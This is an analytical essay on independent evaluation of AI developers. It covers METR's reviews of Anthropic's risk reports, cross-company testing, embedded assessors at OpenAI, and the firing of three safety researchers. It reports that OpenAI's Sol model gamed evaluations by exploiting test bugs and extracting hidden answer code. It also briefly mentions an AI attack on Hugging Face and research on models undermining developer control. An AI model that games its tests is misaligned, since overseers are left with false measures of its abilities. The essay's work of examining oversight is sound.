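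An estimate just below a threshold can fairly be summarised as "not yet" or "quite possibly already", but the two summaries would lead to different decisions. Suppose the threshold is exactly 2 and the estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure). The chance that the company has crossed the threshold is then about 46 per cent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

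In the earlier reviews, METR criticized the argument but accepted the conclusion, so the company could publish the criticism without changing its plans. A dispute about a threshold is different, because a developer sets thresholds to decide when it must act. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, could request an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

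### Rivals testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic used long simulated conversations in which a model faced difficult or high-stakes situations. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that it wanted to compare notes because designing such scenarios involves more choices than any single research team can explore. The reasoning models generally resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. OpenAI's o3 also came out as better aligned than a Claude model, a result Anthropic had no commercial reason to want.

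The exchange has an advantage that an ordinary outside review lacks. Suppose each company has run its tests on both models, with these invented rates of bad behaviour:

| | Company A's model | Company B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's tests | 2% | 8% |
| Company B's tests | 8% | 2% |

Each company would conclude from its own tests alone that its model is four times as safe as its rival's. The full table suggests that each has trained its model to pass the tests it already had. If B's tests had also shown 2 per cent for A's model and 8 per cent for B's, the more likely explanation would be that B's model really behaves worse.

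METR's review of Opus 4.6 recommended that Anthropic set aside some tests that nobody may use while improving a model, so that the results would show more than success at known tests. A rival's unpublished tests would serve the same purpose without anyone having to enforce that rule.

The exercise still fell far short of a standing system of mutual criticism. Each company chose its own tests, and the models were already on the market. Each company gains if customers lose faith in its rival, but publishing a harsh report risks receiving one in return, so both may prefer mild findings. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the tests and publishing all four results together.

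### One model, three estimates

A single evaluator can get very different results from the same test runs, as METR found in summer 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here is how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. It exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods, and in one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

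METR published three estimates, which depend on how it treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. To see how this can happen, suppose Sol tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if METR counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if it discards those four tasks and 70 per cent if it counts them as successes. Few tasks in METR's collection are very long, so a handful of results on them can change the whole estimate.

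Counting cheating as failure measures the ability Sol showed by honest means. This probably understates what Sol could do, because it may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. This scoring is reasonable for comparing models, but it is the less cautious choice for a safety decision. Counting cheating as success is more relevant when the concern is a criminal who wants a result and doesn't care how Sol gets it, but many of these shortcuts work only in a test.

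METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, but based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it, and OpenAI supplied much of the evidence.

Apollo Research had examined the same model for deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. METR concentrated on capability because it thought this mattered more for the risk from current models. The two areas were linked, though, because Sol's behaviour largely determined the capability estimate. Sol cheated on some tasks, and specialists in both areas could have worked on the key question of how many of those it could have solved honestly. Closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks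 would answer that question without either side having to persuade the other which way of counting is right.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who receives only a finished model cannot check how the company built or used it. In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for a slower pace of development, with embedded assessors as a first step. These are outside evaluators who work inside a company under agreed terms of access and publication.

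METR had already begun such work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies' models were better tuned to the benchmarks. An outside team with no stake in the answer can publish both explanations more comfortably than a company's own staff can.

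On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists common rules on access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe how two of the four agreements will work. They compare with METR's work at Anthropic as follows:

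| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much does AI speed up research at the company? | Do models try to undermine their developer's control? | How well do OpenAI's own behaviour tests work? |
| Method | Analysis of internal data and about 15 interviews | Assessment of training, testing and internal use | Review of tests and past transcripts, plus some of Transluce's own tests |
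| Duration | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks from early December |
| Access | Company data, but no unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models | Six people with limited access | A few models, at least one of them internal |
| Publication | METR shares its main conclusions freely, and Anthropic may redact evidence | Public reports, in which Apollo may explain the limits on its work | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may ask for redactions and bars results on internal models |
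| Disputes | METR may disclose that redactions affected its findings | OpenAI's common procedure for assessors | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board's safety committee |

The three teams are answering different questions, so they cannot disagree about much. The arrangement resembles Kitcher's division of scientific work more than a debate. That may be the best use of a few dozen skilled people, but a company gets no warning when one team is wrong.

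The two OpenAI projects overlap at one point. Apollo Research will study whether evaluations can bring out attempts to undermine control, and Transluce will study whether OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour. If both examined the same transcripts separately, OpenAI could count how often one team found a problem the other missed, and use this to estimate how correlated their errors are with little extra work. But Transluce may not publish results on internal models, so the public would see only part of the comparison.

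### How independent the outsiders are

Transluce and METR took no payment for their work inside the companies, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and OpenAI will pay for the computing that Transluce needs. Access probably matters more to the two evaluators than money. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI early in 2027 for a larger assessment, and OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. An evaluator can notice that a friendly relationship brings better evidence, even if the company makes no threats.

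The rules on publication have been changing. For the 2025 pilot, METR and Anthropic had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it let METR tell the public that a review was under way. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's article on Sol. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of this review. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Such a warning helps readers judge a published article, but they would not see an article that a company had blocked.

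For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assesses AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company. It then asked the companies which non-public facts it could include in the public version. The companies had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. But their choice of which facts to approve can still distort the picture. Suppose METR learns six reassuring facts and four worrying ones, and the companies approve all six reassuring facts but only two of the worrying ones. A quarter of the published facts would be worrying, when the true share was 40 per cent. METR's overall judgment could still take account of all ten, and METR could reduce the distortion by saying which conclusions rested on claims it had to withhold.

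By autumn the restrictions applied mostly to evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and safety groups have their own reasons not to speed up a race. METR was at least able to describe which important evidence it had to leave out.

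The redactions also prevent other experts from interpreting the hidden evidence. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together, so other experts might have read it differently. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, took the main finding seriously despite these limits, but outsiders can do little more than accept or doubt it. Anthropic could get a second opinion and still protect its secrets by letting another evaluator read the same material under the same promise of secrecy and write a separate interpretation.

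### Critics of the OpenAI programme

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of the promise.

MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports more specific complaints from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's terms require it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who gets in touch but is not on an approved list.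 Von Arx argued that employees are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This partly answers the complaint, because a determined assessor can probably reach a particular employee. It doesn't help an employee who knows about a problem no assessor has thought to ask about and who would rather talk without the company involved. In 2025 METR could contact Anthropic's volunteers privately, but it interviewed only one of them before publication. By autumn 2026 it had interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic.

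*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time because announcing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. A delay makes less sense when assessors find that a company's tests are poor or its argument is weak. Attackers gain little from knowing this, and customers and regulators may need to know it before a launch.

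### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, six weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dispute concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

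The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

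OpenAI answered the next day. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a significant breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with the researchers raising safety concerns.

It is unclear from the public evidence who is right about the alleged violation, because neither the policies nor the investigation's findings are available in enough detail to check. But OpenAI and the researchers are partly arguing about different things. Even if the three broke a reasonable rule, their dismissal could still frighten people who have broken none. The same fear kept some of the nuclear regulator's staff from filing dissents.

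This fear would matter more once assessors arrived. An OpenAI employee who sees a problem in a test has to guess whether mentioning it to an assessor is part of the job or grounds for dismissal. The company could reduce this uncertainty with a short written rule on what staff may tell each assessor without asking first. It could also promise not to dismiss anyone for a disclosure made under that rule, even if the disclosure is mistaken. OpenAI could take both steps and still forbid leaks to people outside the programme.

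### Who has to answer an objection

The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports meet some of the conditions for structured conflict. METR knows which document it is criticising, grades each objection by its consequences and publishes the objections that remain after the company has responded. Anthropic has answered many questions and rewritten many passages. But the company chooses which objections to answer, and no executive has to hear both sides before deciding.

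The evaluators rarely respond to one another. In 2025 METR needed Anthropic's permission to ask Apollo Research what it had seen while testing an early version of Opus 4. METR and the Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote separate reviews of the same report, and the procedure did not require either to explain why it had raised an objection that the other had not. Comparing the two lists of objections would have taken little work. An objection that only one team raised might be a mistake or the most useful point in either review.

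Nobody in these arrangements does the custodian's job. OpenAI, the company under assessment, decides how much access each assessor gets. Its board's Safety and Security Committee could take on part of the role. Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, and can take complaints directly to the committee. Transluce's published terms do not oblige the committee to reply or to delay a release while it considers a finding. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the same committee, so its members have already had one chance to show how they treat criticism from below.

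Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a format that would make it easier to demand replies. The developer states its safety claims, and the assessor tries to verify or falsify them. Heron's company might claim that its monitor catches at least 95 of 100 attacks by outside specialists. If the assessor's specialists get 12 of 100 attacks past it, the company has to withdraw the claim, dispute the test or restrict the model. It cannot reply that the monitor is good overall. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Its format does not remove that risk, because someone still has to set a consequence for a false claim.

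Such a consequence could apply in disputes like the one over Anthropic's August threshold. The company could agree in advance to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever an outside reviewer finds that plausible, until both sides have run a test they accept. False alarms would be likely with estimates as close to the limit as 1.97, but the company could tolerate them if the first required action were small, such as a two-week pause in wider internal use, similar to the ten-day delay suggested for Heron. The reviewer would also need a deadline for the test.
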